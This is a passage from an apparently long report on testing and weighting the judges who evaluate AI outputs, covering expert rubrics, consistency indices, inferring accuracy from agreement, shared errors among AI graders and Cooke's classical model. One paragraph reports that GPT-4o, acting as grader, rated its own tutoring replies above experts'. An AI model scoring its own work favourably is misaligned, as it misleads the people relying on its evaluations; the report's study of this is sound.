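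This could mean the experts' stated criteria were not the ones they used. Lin and colleagues also point out that the experts described their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalisations. But the evidence is weak. One expert accounts for nearly half of the total fall, and another's drop of 2.3 points could come from a change in just one of 43 scores. The editing technique was also designed to change facts in a model, and a small model may have handled a longer description poorly. A current model given the criteria in its prompt might well make better use of them.

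In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to extract expertise from what experts do. They gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations in which a child had made a mistake in mathematics, each with a reply by a novice tutor and one by an expert. GPT-4o wrote out the experts' thinking as a list of steps. They compared this list with a three-step framework that other researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors.

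GPT-4o wrote better replies to new mistakes with the steps from the conversations than with the interview framework, by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. People with no experience of tutoring mathematics also wrote better replies with the steps, by about half a point.

The details support a more modest claim than the one in the title. About four-fifths of the novices' gain was in how caring their replies sounded, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. The first step on the list from the conversations was to acknowledge the child's effort, which anyone can do. The framework from the interviews was a set of strategies to choose from, and "Encourage the student" was only one of many. The knowledge from the interviews might have worked as well if it had been written as clearer instructions. Given general tips on correcting students from two university websites, GPT-4o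 wrote replies of about the same overall quality, though they were less useful.

GPT-4o also graded the replies. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of eight experienced tutors (a rank correlation of .71 on 40 replies), but it rated its own replies above the ones the experts had written. Cho and colleagues measured the quality of replies but didn't test whether the steps predict what these experts would say to the next child, so the steps may be good advice even if they don't explain the experts' judgment well.

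Both studies give some reason to collect experts' decisions as well as their descriptions. Interviews can still be useful. Asking about particular incidents, which is very different from asking for someone's criteria in general, worked well with Kahneman and Klein's intensive-care nurses.

### When giving reasons changes the verdict

Asking people for reasons can also change the judgment they are explaining. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed moderately with the tasters, with an average correlation of .55. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was only .11. Wilson and Schooler propose that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their preferences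 to fit them.

Describing a face can similarly make it harder to recognize. In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery and later asked them to find the robber among eight photographs. Of those who had spent five minutes describing his face, 38% picked the right photograph, compared with 64% of those who had done something else.

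Alogna and colleagues (2014) organised a replication in dozens of laboratories and found that the effect is real but smaller than the original experiment suggested. Writing the description shortly before seeing the photographs lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points, while writing it straight after the video and then waiting 20 minutes lowered them by only 4.

The robber was always among the photographs, so these results can't show whether describing him made people worse at recognising him or just less willing to pick anyone. In signal detection theory, the first would be a loss of sensitivity and the second a stricter criterion.

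Grading a legal memo is also very different from tasting jam or remembering a stranger's face, because working through the reasons may well improve the verdict on a memo. The risk that explaining a judgment will distort it is probably greatest for judgments of style or overall impression. An organiser can reduce this risk by recording the verdict before asking for an explanation, although a judge who expects to be asked may still lean towards whatever is easiest to defend.

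### Criteria that change during grading

Using a rubric assumes that the judge's standard doesn't change. Lin and colleagues asked their experts to score some of the proposals again after about three months, and only 37.5% of the scores were the same. The rest changed by one point, more often up than down. All the percentages they report are multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been tiny.

Judges also change their criteria within a single session, which researchers call "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover some of those criteria only by reading the outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) looked for this drift in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts, ordinary users and five language models wrote criteria for the same tasks, first from the prompt alone and then again after seeing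 answers to it.

Experts, ordinary users and language models all changed their criteria after reading the answers. Experts had written many of their factual and educational criteria beforehand, while ordinary users cared more about whether an answer was easy to use. Both groups of people added criteria in response to errors and omissions in the answers, but the language models did not. All three groups also began to write criteria about features that happened to appear in the answers they read.

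Revising a rubric after reading a model's answers can make it better or worse. An expert who sees a meal plan that ignores the patient's medication has a good reason to add a criterion. But a rubric fitted closely to one model's answers may miss the next model's failures, and if the early answers share a flaw, the rubric may not penalize it.

Some revisions to criteria have little to do with the expert's standard. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The developers drafted criteria for an automated judge and asked teaching experts to revise them. When the experts disagreed with the judge's scores, they clarified the wording, adjusted the scales and added context. They were correcting how that particular judge applied the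 criteria. They made only small changes because they couldn't immediately see how an edit affected the scores.

The team then asked the experts to rate the chatbot's answers with the finished criteria, to compare their ratings with the automated judge's. The experts had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a justification for each. They found this so tedious that the developers took over the rating, although one developer had said of the team, "We are not experts in this domain."

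## How to test judges who cannot give their reasons

An organiser can test a judge without knowing how the judge decides. The organiser compares the judge's verdicts with the known source of each item, with a later outcome or, if neither is available, with other people's verdicts. The options depend on the job.

| Judges | Available check | Known-answer items | Hidden repeats | Unfamiliar material |
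|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who spot AI text and faces | Known source | Easy to make | Easy | Output of a new model |
| Turing-test interrogators | Known source | Every conversation | Transcripts only | A new model or persona |
| Professionals who grade AI work | Mostly other judges | Work with planted errors | Possible, but slow for long work | Work by a new model |
| Researchers who choose proposals | Other judges; outcomes are rare | Finished projects the judge hasn't heard of | Possible after some weeks | Proposals on a new topic |
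| Red-teamers | Whether the attack worked; other judges for severity | Models with planted weaknesses | Severity ratings only | A new kind of product |
| Editors and readers who pick texts | Other judges | None for quality | Easy for short texts | A new genre |

Outcomes are rare for research proposals mainly because someone has to pay for the research. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn did so on a small scale, recruiting 24 researchers to choose experiments on fixed problems and scoring them by the results. For *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six AI models read seven recent papers, propose 415 small experiments in sets of five, and rank each set. Kanke tried to carry out every proposal, including those ranked last. The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable of the five more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no evidence that it did better than the experiment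 the model had written down first.

The judges in this study were AI models, but a fellowship could test its mentors the same way, since each experiment ran for at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor. A pilot that small can't settle whether a four-month project would have been worthwhile. The study's outcomes were also partly judgments, because three AI auditors decided which experiments were valuable. A small pilot can still correct a first impression. Kanke cites research in which AI-generated ideas were rated more novel than human ones but lost their advantage once researchers carried the ideas out.

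### Known answers and unfamiliar material

In a known-answer test, the organiser mixes items with known verdicts into the judge's ordinary work. The judge shouldn't be able to recognise these items, because people may take more care when they know they are being tested. A short test gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a judge gets 54 out of 60 items right, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 95%.

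Nobody knows the correct grade for a legal memo, but an organiser can take a good memo, change a filing deadline to a wrong date, and see whether the grade falls. The lawyers who compared answers written at three levels of quality took roughly this kind of test. A developer can also test red-teamers this way by planting 20 weaknesses in a model and counting how many they find. But planted flaws only cover problems the organiser has thought of.

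Known answers can also mislead if they don't resemble the real work. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling data. Some warned that an unrepresentative answer key will systematically miss mistakes. For example, if a test for people who spot AI text uses only models whose output they edit every day, it can't show whether they depend on words typical of those models.

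The remedy is to test judges separately on familiar material and on material unlike what they have practised on. A large drop on the unfamiliar part suggests that the judge learned cues specific to the old material, as Russell and colleagues' Expert 3 seems to have done. When the source of the material is known, organisers can get fresh test items from each new model with almost no work. For graders and researchers, someone has to construct the new items, so organisers will probably test these judges less often, although their material changes just as quickly.

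### Hidden repeats

When there are no known answers, an organiser can still test whether judges are consistent by showing them the same item twice without telling them. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases. Five of the cases appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates differed by at most 10 percentage points in 62% of these repeats, by 11 to 20 points in 25%, and by more than 20 points in 13%.

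Experts' self-agreement can vary a lot between questions about the same item. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) had experts tag the errors in 90 AI-written descriptions of video clips a second time. For the Italian descriptions, kappa between the two passes was .66 for wording that sounded like English, .26 for a wrongly described action and .19 for a missing name. The last figure is odd, because whether a name is missing seems like a matter of fact. Perhaps the experts overlooked the omission once, or weren't sure when a description needed a name. The figure is also imprecise, because it is based on only 26 missing-name tags.

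Few researchers check how consistently annotators repeat their own labels. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 reported this. One of their interviewees said of checking your own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Some projects include too few repeats to assess individuals. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), an evaluation of AI speech translation, put five repeated items into each survey of 630. That might expose someone clicking at random, but not much else.

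Repeats can also show whether a disagreement comes from error or from different standards. Nobody could tell which it was for the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting people answer that an item can't be judged, which separates items that lack needed information from instructions that are too vague.

There is no accepted interval between the two showings. After an hour the judge may remember the first verdict, which makes the judge look more consistent than they are. After three months the judge's standard may have changed for good reasons. Using both short and long intervals would help. A judge who is consistent within a week but not across months has probably changed standards, while one who is inconsistent within a week is unreliable.

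### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Consistency is easy to achieve without any skill, for example by giving every output a 5. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, named after three researchers, therefore also requires a judge to distinguish between items:

index = variance between different items / variance across repeats of the same item

Suppose two judges each rate three outputs twice, on a scale from 1 to 10. For each judge, the top of the fraction is the variance of the three outputs' average ratings, multiplied by two because each output has two ratings. The bottom is the average variance within the three pairs of ratings.

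| Judge | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Between outputs | Across repeats | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Bruno | 4, 7 | 5, 6 | 8, 5 | 0.67 | 3.17 | 0.2 |

Ada separates the outputs clearly and changes each rating by only one point. Bruno's ratings of the same output differ more than his average ratings of different outputs. On a long test, random ratings would give a score of about 1. Three outputs are far too few for a real test, because random ratings would give a score above 9.5 about one time in 20. Judges' scores are comparable only if they rate the same outputs, since a more varied set raises everyone's score.

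The index doesn't measure whether Ada is right. Suppose the outputs are 250, 550 and 850 words long, and she gives one point per hundred words, sometimes rounding down and sometimes up. She would produce the ratings in the table without reading the outputs. An organiser could detect this by including some long outputs that are obviously bad, or by checking how closely her ratings follow length and other features that shouldn't matter.

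Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, accept that a high index is necessary but not sufficient for expertise. They tested how much skill the index captures in two tasks that have correct answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target. The researchers ranked the participants by the index, which does not use the correct answers, and by their actual accuracy. The two rankings correlated at .46 for arithmetic and .68 for golf.

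This is fairly impressive for a measure that ignores where the target is, but a simpler measure did better. When Weiss and colleagues ranked people by how close they came to the group's average answer, their rankings correlated with accuracy at .70 and .89. The group's average substitutes well for the truth when most people are reasonably good at the task and don't all err in the same direction.

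The best practical support for the index comes from simulated air traffic control. The index fell when participants had to handle more planes and rose with training, even after the number of accidents had stopped falling. Weiss (2007), in *Performance Evaluation of Expert Team Members*, explains that skilled people make too few errors for an error count to distinguish them, whereas the time a plane takes to cross their sector can be measured on every flight. But the researchers came to prefer crossing time only during the research, so they may have chosen a measure that happened to suit the index.

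The index may also fail to separate experts from well-informed outsiders. If pilots and geography students rated the weather risk of the same flights, the students might know enough about weather to rate them as consistently as the pilots. Their ratings could still be a worse guide to whether a flight is safe.

Some evidence links consistency and discrimination to accuracy more generally. Mellers and colleagues tested "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of participants in tournaments on world events. When asked what probabilities phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain" meant, superforecasters drew sharper distinctions than less accurate forecasters and students, and were at least as consistent. But across all participants, the correlation between consistency and discrimination was only .22 in one survey and .39 in another, so a judge who does well on one may do poorly on the other.

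For AI evaluation, the index seems most useful for ruling out graders. One who scores near 1 on a long test adds little but noise, whatever their credentials. The method works only on tasks that a person can repeat. Someone can rate the same chatbot answer twice, but a red-teamer who has found a weakness can't search for it again from scratch.

### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement between judges can say something about their accuracy, under strict assumptions. Suppose two judges choose between two answers. Each is right with probability p, and one judge's errors are unrelated to the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

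a = p² + (1 − p)²

which rearranges to

(2p − 1)² = 2a − 1

If the judges agree 71% of the time, about the figure for GDPval's experts, the right-hand side is .42. Its square root is about .65, so each judge is right about 82% of the time. This is only an illustration, because GDPval also allowed ties. Agreement of 53%, like that of TASTE's researchers before discussion, would imply an accuracy of about 62%. Judges who agree barely more often than chance may therefore still be right noticeably more often than chance, which is why combining many weak verdicts can work.

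The equation has a second solution, because two judges who are each right only 18% of the time would also agree on 71% of items. This could happen with synthetic faces, where some groups of people do worse than chance. Agreement alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the judges are interpreting the evidence correctly or taking it to mean the opposite of what it does.

The same formula caps one judge's accuracy if both verdicts come from hidden repeats. A judge who repeats 82% of their own two-way choices can be right at most 90% of the time, as long as they don't remember their first answers. Any steady bias would lower their accuracy further, since a biased judge makes the same mistake both times.

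### When judges share their mistakes

The step from agreement to accuracy fails when judges tend to be wrong about the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AI judges accept the same false claim. The same reasoning works for any two-way choice. If both judges have error rate e, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

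both wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e)

The judges disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

1 − a = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

With agreement fixed at 71%, the implied accuracy depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of each judge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| .2 | 76% |
| .3 | 71% |
| .4 | 59% |
| .42 | 50% |

So two judges who agree 71% of the time might be quite good or no better than chance. Correlations in this range are realistic, at least for AI judges. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open-weight models judge the same claims and found that their errors on false claims had an average correlation of about .25. In some conditions, as many as 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

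People can share errors for equally ordinary reasons. Two graders who both reward length will agree about a long, bad answer. Uneven difficulty also raises agreement, even when the judges share no bias. Suppose half the items are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the rest so hard that everyone guesses. Each judge is right 75% of the time, and two judges agree on 75% of the items, but from that agreement the formula for independent errors would put their accuracy at 85%.

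Choosing judges who are as different as possible may help less than expected. In one comparison, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from .36 to .26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. How often two judges are wrong together also depends on how often each is wrong, so a judge who is different but inaccurate is a poor safeguard. Gorbett and colleagues also cite an estimate that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides about two votes' worth of independent information.

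Checking whether models contradict themselves can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other 4, they reject the true claim, and their answers look as consistent as correct ones. The number of shared contradictions is therefore a minimum for the number of shared errors.

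An organiser could test a judge's consistency by asking which of two answers is better and, some weeks later, which is worse. A judge who names the same answer both times was wrong at least once or has changed their mind. But a judge who always prefers the longer answer would pass.

Disagreement between judges is often more informative than agreement. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, two automated judges agreed closely about which answers were correct but shared about two-thirds of their errors. Where they disagreed, human graders also disagreed 27% of the time, more than eight times as often as on items where the automated judges agreed. Disagreement between automated judges is a good way to find items that need a closer look, but the other items still need some checking because the judges can make the same mistakes.

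### Estimating accuracy from the pattern of agreement

With three or more judges, an organiser no longer has to assume that they are all equally good. Suppose Ada, Bruno and Chen make two-way choices with independent errors. Ada and Bruno agree 74% of the time, Ada and Chen 66%, and Bruno and Chen 62%. For any two judges,

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The three pairs give .48 (Ada and Bruno), .32 (Ada and Chen) and .24 (Bruno and Chen). Multiplying the two figures that involve Ada and dividing by the third gives .48 × .32 / .24 = .64. This is the square of her 2p − 1, so her 2p − 1 is .8 and she is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for Bruno and 70% for Chen, without anyone needing to know the correct answers.

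The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979. It describes each judge by a table of how often they give each verdict for each true answer, which distinguishes a judge who raises too many false alarms from one who misses too much. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when there are at least three raters of varying reliability and agreement is modest. A program usually starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as provisionally correct. It calculates each judge's table from those verdicts, then uses the tables to recalculate how likely each answer is for each item, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

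Consensus theory, which grew out of similar ideas, describes each judge more simply. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* (1997) applied it to doctors' readings of elbow X-rays and compared the results with the findings at follow-up. The model assumes that a rater is as good at recognising an injury as at recognising its absence. In 1,200 simulated data sets, its estimates held up fairly well even when that assumption was false. They were accurate when the raters were highly competent, but an organiser needs the estimates least in that case.

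All these models assume that every item has one true answer and that the judges' errors are independent once that answer is fixed. They also need a way to tell the true answers from their opposites, because reversing every answer would fit the pattern of agreement equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), for example, sides with the majority, which makes a panel that is mostly wrong look mostly right.

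Shared bias can reverse the ranking of judges. Suppose Ada and Bruno are each right 70% of the time but rely on the same misleading cue, so they agree on 90% of items. Chen is right 90% of the time, doesn't use the cue, and agrees with each of them on 66%. The three-judge calculation gives estimated accuracies of 95% for Ada and Bruno and 68% for Chen. If the organiser weighted the judges by these estimates, Chen's verdicts would count least.

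Assuming one true answer causes a different problem for Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, who disagreed partly about what a good answer is. If two of them had shared a standard on disclaimers, a model that makes this assumption would have treated the third as inaccurate. These models suit factual questions better, such as whether a report names the right building.

A few items with known answers protect against the worst failures. In the misleading example, the estimates predict that on 20 such items Ada and Bruno will each get about 19 right and Chen about 14. Ada and Bruno would actually each get about 14 right, and Chen about 18.

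## How to calibrate and weight expert judges

Known-answer items show how often a judge is right about AI texts and about human ones. How far to trust an accusation also depends on how common AI texts are. Russell and colleagues' experts had a true positive rate of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 4% on their first batch, in which half the articles came from an AI. Suppose they check 1,000 texts, of which only 50 (5%) are AI-written:

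- correct accusations: .927 × 50 = 46
- false accusations: .04 × 950 = 38
- share of accusations that are right: 46 / (46 + 38) = 55%

Russell and colleagues also give the false positive rate as 3.3%, which matches the experts' individual results and would raise the share of correct accusations to 60%. A majority vote should do better, since the panel of five accused none of the 150 human writers. But zero in 150 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%, at which only 72% of the panel's accusations would be right.

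### Moving the criterion

A judge can make accusations more reliable by demanding stronger evidence. The best policy is to accuse only when such a text is more than β times as common among AI texts as among human ones, where

β = (human texts / AI texts) × (cost of a false accusation / cost of a missed AI text)

If the judge's impressions follow the two bell curves of signal detection theory, the best criterion is c = ln(β) / d′. The experts' sensitivity, d′, was about 3.2. The table shows how a judge with that sensitivity would classify the same 1,000 texts under three criteria.

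| Situation the criterion suits | c | AI texts caught, of 50 | Human texts accused, of 950 | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the texts are AI, errors equally costly | 0 | 47 | 52 | 48% |
| 5% are AI, errors equally costly | 0.92 | 38 | 6 | 87% |
| 5% are AI, a false accusation is ten times as costly | 1.64 | 24 | 1 | 98% |

The last row is the least certain, because it depends on the far tail of the curve, where real judges may not fit the formula. Judges also can't set their criterion to 0.92 on request. An organiser can instead collect confidence ratings, act only on the most confident accusations, and use known-answer items to measure the resulting error rates. Telling judges how rare AI texts are should also help, particularly if they have practised on batches that were half AI.

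### Strict and lenient graders

Graders who pass or fail answers have a criterion too. If they all grade the same answers, a strict grader lowers every model's score and the comparison stays fair. Otherwise, a model may look good because its answers went to a lenient grader.

Psychometricians correct for this in exams with a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the strictness of the examiners together. For pass-or-fail grades it takes the form

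ln(chance of a pass / chance of a fail) = quality of answer − strictness of grader − difficulty of criterion

Suppose Farah passes 50% of model X's answers and Goran passes 73% of model Y's. Both also grade the same batch of answers by a third model, of which Farah passes 27% and Goran 73%. On the log-odds scale these two rates are about −1 and 1, so Farah is 2 units stricter. Model X's 50% with Farah is 0 on this scale, so it would score 2 with Goran, a pass rate of 88%. Model X is therefore better than model Y, although its raw pass rate was lower.

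The example treats all of a model's answers as equally good, but the full method estimates the quality of each one. The logarithmic scale keeps pass rates between 0% and 100%. Simply adding the 46-point difference between the graders would turn a 60% pass rate from Farah into 106% from Goran.

Correcting for grader strictness requires having graders score a shared batch of answers, or at least assigning answers to graders at random. Otherwise, you can't tell whether low scores reflect a strict grader or a weak model. The correction also measures only how strict graders are relative to each other.

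A single strictness score for each rater can hide differences between factors. Jafari and colleagues' Raters B and C seem about equally strict when their scores are averaged over all eight factors (3.76 and 3.64), but Rater C scored boundaries 1.4 points lower than Rater B and likelihood of harm 0.8 points higher. A model that estimates each rater's strictness separately for each factor would account for this. Correcting for strictness would hardly matter in HealthBench, because general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variance in physicians' verdicts.

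### What confidence is worth

Confidence tracked accuracy for some groups in the earlier studies, namely super-recognisers looking at synthetic faces and the student interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. As a group, Russell and colleagues' experts showed some awareness of difficulty. Their average confidence was between 4.38 and 4.48 on the first three batches and fell to 4.21 on the undisguised o1-pro articles, where their average true positive rate fell from about 94% to 79%. Confidence fell only slightly for such a large drop in true positive rate, most of which came from Expert 3.

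In TASTE, researchers agreed more when they were strongly confident after discussion. There were no outcomes to check their confidence against, so it may have reflected only how widely others shared their view.

Confidence was misleading in other groups. Russell and colleagues' non-experts performed near chance but were nearly as confident as the experts, and the ordinary controls in the super-recogniser study were no more accurate when they felt more confident. Confidence seems most useful among people who have already shown some skill at the task, but even then it can fail. Sulimani and colleagues' participants recognised faces well above chance, but their confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy.

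An organiser can measure how a judge's confidence relates to accuracy by grouping the judge's known-answer items by stated confidence. If the judge's "90% sure" verdicts are right only 70% of the time, the organiser should read that judge's 90% as 70%. This corrects overconfidence, but it can't help with a judge who is right 70% of the time at every level of confidence, because that judge's confidence ratings don't indicate which verdicts are more likely to be right.

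### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed a way to turn such checks into weights. Analysts have used Cooke's "classical model" to combine experts' estimates of volcanic hazards, nuclear safety and the melting of ice sheets. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the procedure in detail.

The experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning, in which experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained salmonella. Experts aren't supposed to know the figure, which was 200. Each expert states three quantiles. Quantiles of 50, 250 and 900,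 for example, mean that the expert sees a 5% chance that the answer is below 50, an even chance that it is below 250, and a 95% chance that it is below 900.

The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's true answers should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. For N questions, with s for the observed share in each interval and p for the expected share, the analyst calculates

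T = 2N × sum of s × ln(s / p)

The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by luck. It comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, three possible results are:

| True answers in the four intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | .83 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | .39 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | .002 |

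The third expert is badly overconfident, since six of the ten true answers fell outside intervals that should have contained nine. The difference between the first two experts' scores means very little. In Hanea and Nane's example, they gave identical estimates except for four medians, and the expert with the lower score had got those four exactly right. The score counts a true answer equal to the median as falling below it, which upset the balance between answers above and below the medians. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores that are both above .05.

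Anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide intervals, so the method also scores information. The analyst takes a range that covers all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, with a margin of 10% on each side. If r is the fraction of this range that each interval takes up, then

information = sum of p × ln(p / r)

An expert whose quantiles spread the probability evenly over the range scores 0. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score .55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. An expert's information score is the average over all the questions.

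An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if their calibration is below a cutoff. Suppose the three experts in the table have information scores of .55, 1.14 and 2, and the cutoff is .05. The products for the first two are .46 and .44, which gives them weights of 51% and 49%. The third has the narrowest intervals but gets zero weight because their calibration is below the cutoff.

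In practice, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cutoff and keeps the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the known questions. This sometimes gives one expert all the weight.

Finally, the analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their quantiles instead can produce an interval that every expert thinks is very unlikely to contain the answer. For example, if two equally weighted experts give 90% intervals of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, the averaged interval is 5 to 6.

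### The dispute over performance weights

The obvious alternative to performance weighting is to give every expert equal weight, which requires no questions with known answers. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two methods in 33 professional studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 known-answer questions. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in all but one study.

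That result is in-sample, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier comparison and adds that the test used the method's own scoring formula. Both choices favour performance weights, especially when the cutoff was tuned to maximise that score.

For a fairer test, Robert Clemen, an early critic, removed one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and later attempts by others gave mixed results.

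Cooke replied that removing one question biases the test. The bias is real, as an extreme example shows. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another puts it at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail leaves a record that favours the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance. Removing any result shifts the weights against it before they are used to predict it.

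Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. The combined score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weights in-sample, but 1.4 times out-of-sample. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

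The remaining advantage of performance weights comes from sharper forecasts. Out of sample, they were somewhat worse calibrated than equal weights but about twice as informative, which roughly corresponds to 90% intervals half as wide. Someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Cooke co-wrote both of these analyses, so a separate trial is useful. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) had 58 people in eight groups predict 13 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. Tuned performance weights made the typical group's forecast more informative than equal weights did, with equally good calibration. This test was in-sample too, and the researchers stress that improvement isn't guaranteed. When known-answer questions are too expensive, they recommend equal weights over trusting one person with good credentials.

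Critics also doubt that a handful of questions can identify the better experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. A reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objected that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation did not use the extensive public data on experts' performance.

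Cooke and colleagues later used such data to test whether the differences between experts were just noise. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel members 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts with no lasting strengths or weaknesses. If the real differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration should have exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

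This is good evidence that experts in most panels really differ, but not that a short test finds the right weights. In a study of ice sheets with 16 questions, the researchers recalculated the weights using different sets of 13. Eight experts received weight from at least one set, and seven of them got no weight with some sets and all of it with others. Hanea and Nane suggest using at least 15 questions for a typical one-day workshop.

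Adding questions helps less when they resemble each other. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) points out that the p-value assumes independent questions, whereas real ones often concern the same quantity in several regions or years. One unexpected event can then make an expert wrong about many of them. In the paper's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions contained about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

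AI evaluations are especially prone to this problem. Thirty articles by one model share that model's habits, so they are a weaker test of a discriminator's general skill than thirty articles by many models.

### Graders who give verdicts

Some judges of AI could use Cooke's method as it stands. A red-teamer could state quantiles for how many of 1,000 automated attempts at a new attack will succeed, and software could measure the actual number the same day. But Hanea and Nane warn that skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another, so a red-teamer who predicts success rates well might still judge severity badly.

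Most graders give a verdict such as "pass" or "AI-written", which has no quantiles, so the organiser first has to ask for a probability. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, describe a version in which experts sort events into bins, such as 80–90% likely, and the organiser checks how many of the events in each bin occurred. According to Hanea and Nane, this version replaces information with a related measure, entropy, and needs many more known-answer questions. Every bin needs enough cases of its own, because with only ten, a judge whose "90%" really means 70% still has about a 15% chance of being right on at least nine.

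A simpler option is to score each probability individually. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) does this with language models answering multiple-choice questions. A model's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and its weight is proportional to e raised to that score. Giving the correct answer 10% scores −2.3, while giving it 40% scores −0.9, so the method penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

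On one benchmark, weighting three similarly strong models made little difference. A majority vote was right 94.2% of the time and the weighted combination 94.0%. With seven models of mixed quality, weighting raised accuracy from 92.3% to 94.3%. On a harder benchmark, it raised the mixed panel's accuracy from 84.2% to 87.8%, but the best model alone scored 88.0%, so picking the best judge would have worked about as well. These judges were programs answering factual questions, so the results may not carry over to people grading essays.

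If judges give only verdicts, the organiser can weight each vote by ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). This is the best rule when errors are independent and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of item. With three judges, weighting can change the verdict only if one judge outweighs the other two combined. Judges who are right 80%, 75% and 70% of the time get weights of 1.4, 1.1 and 0.8, so the weighted verdict is always the majority verdict, which is right about 85% of the time. With accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, the best judge outweighs the other two, and following that judge gives 90% accuracy, compared with 87% for the majority.

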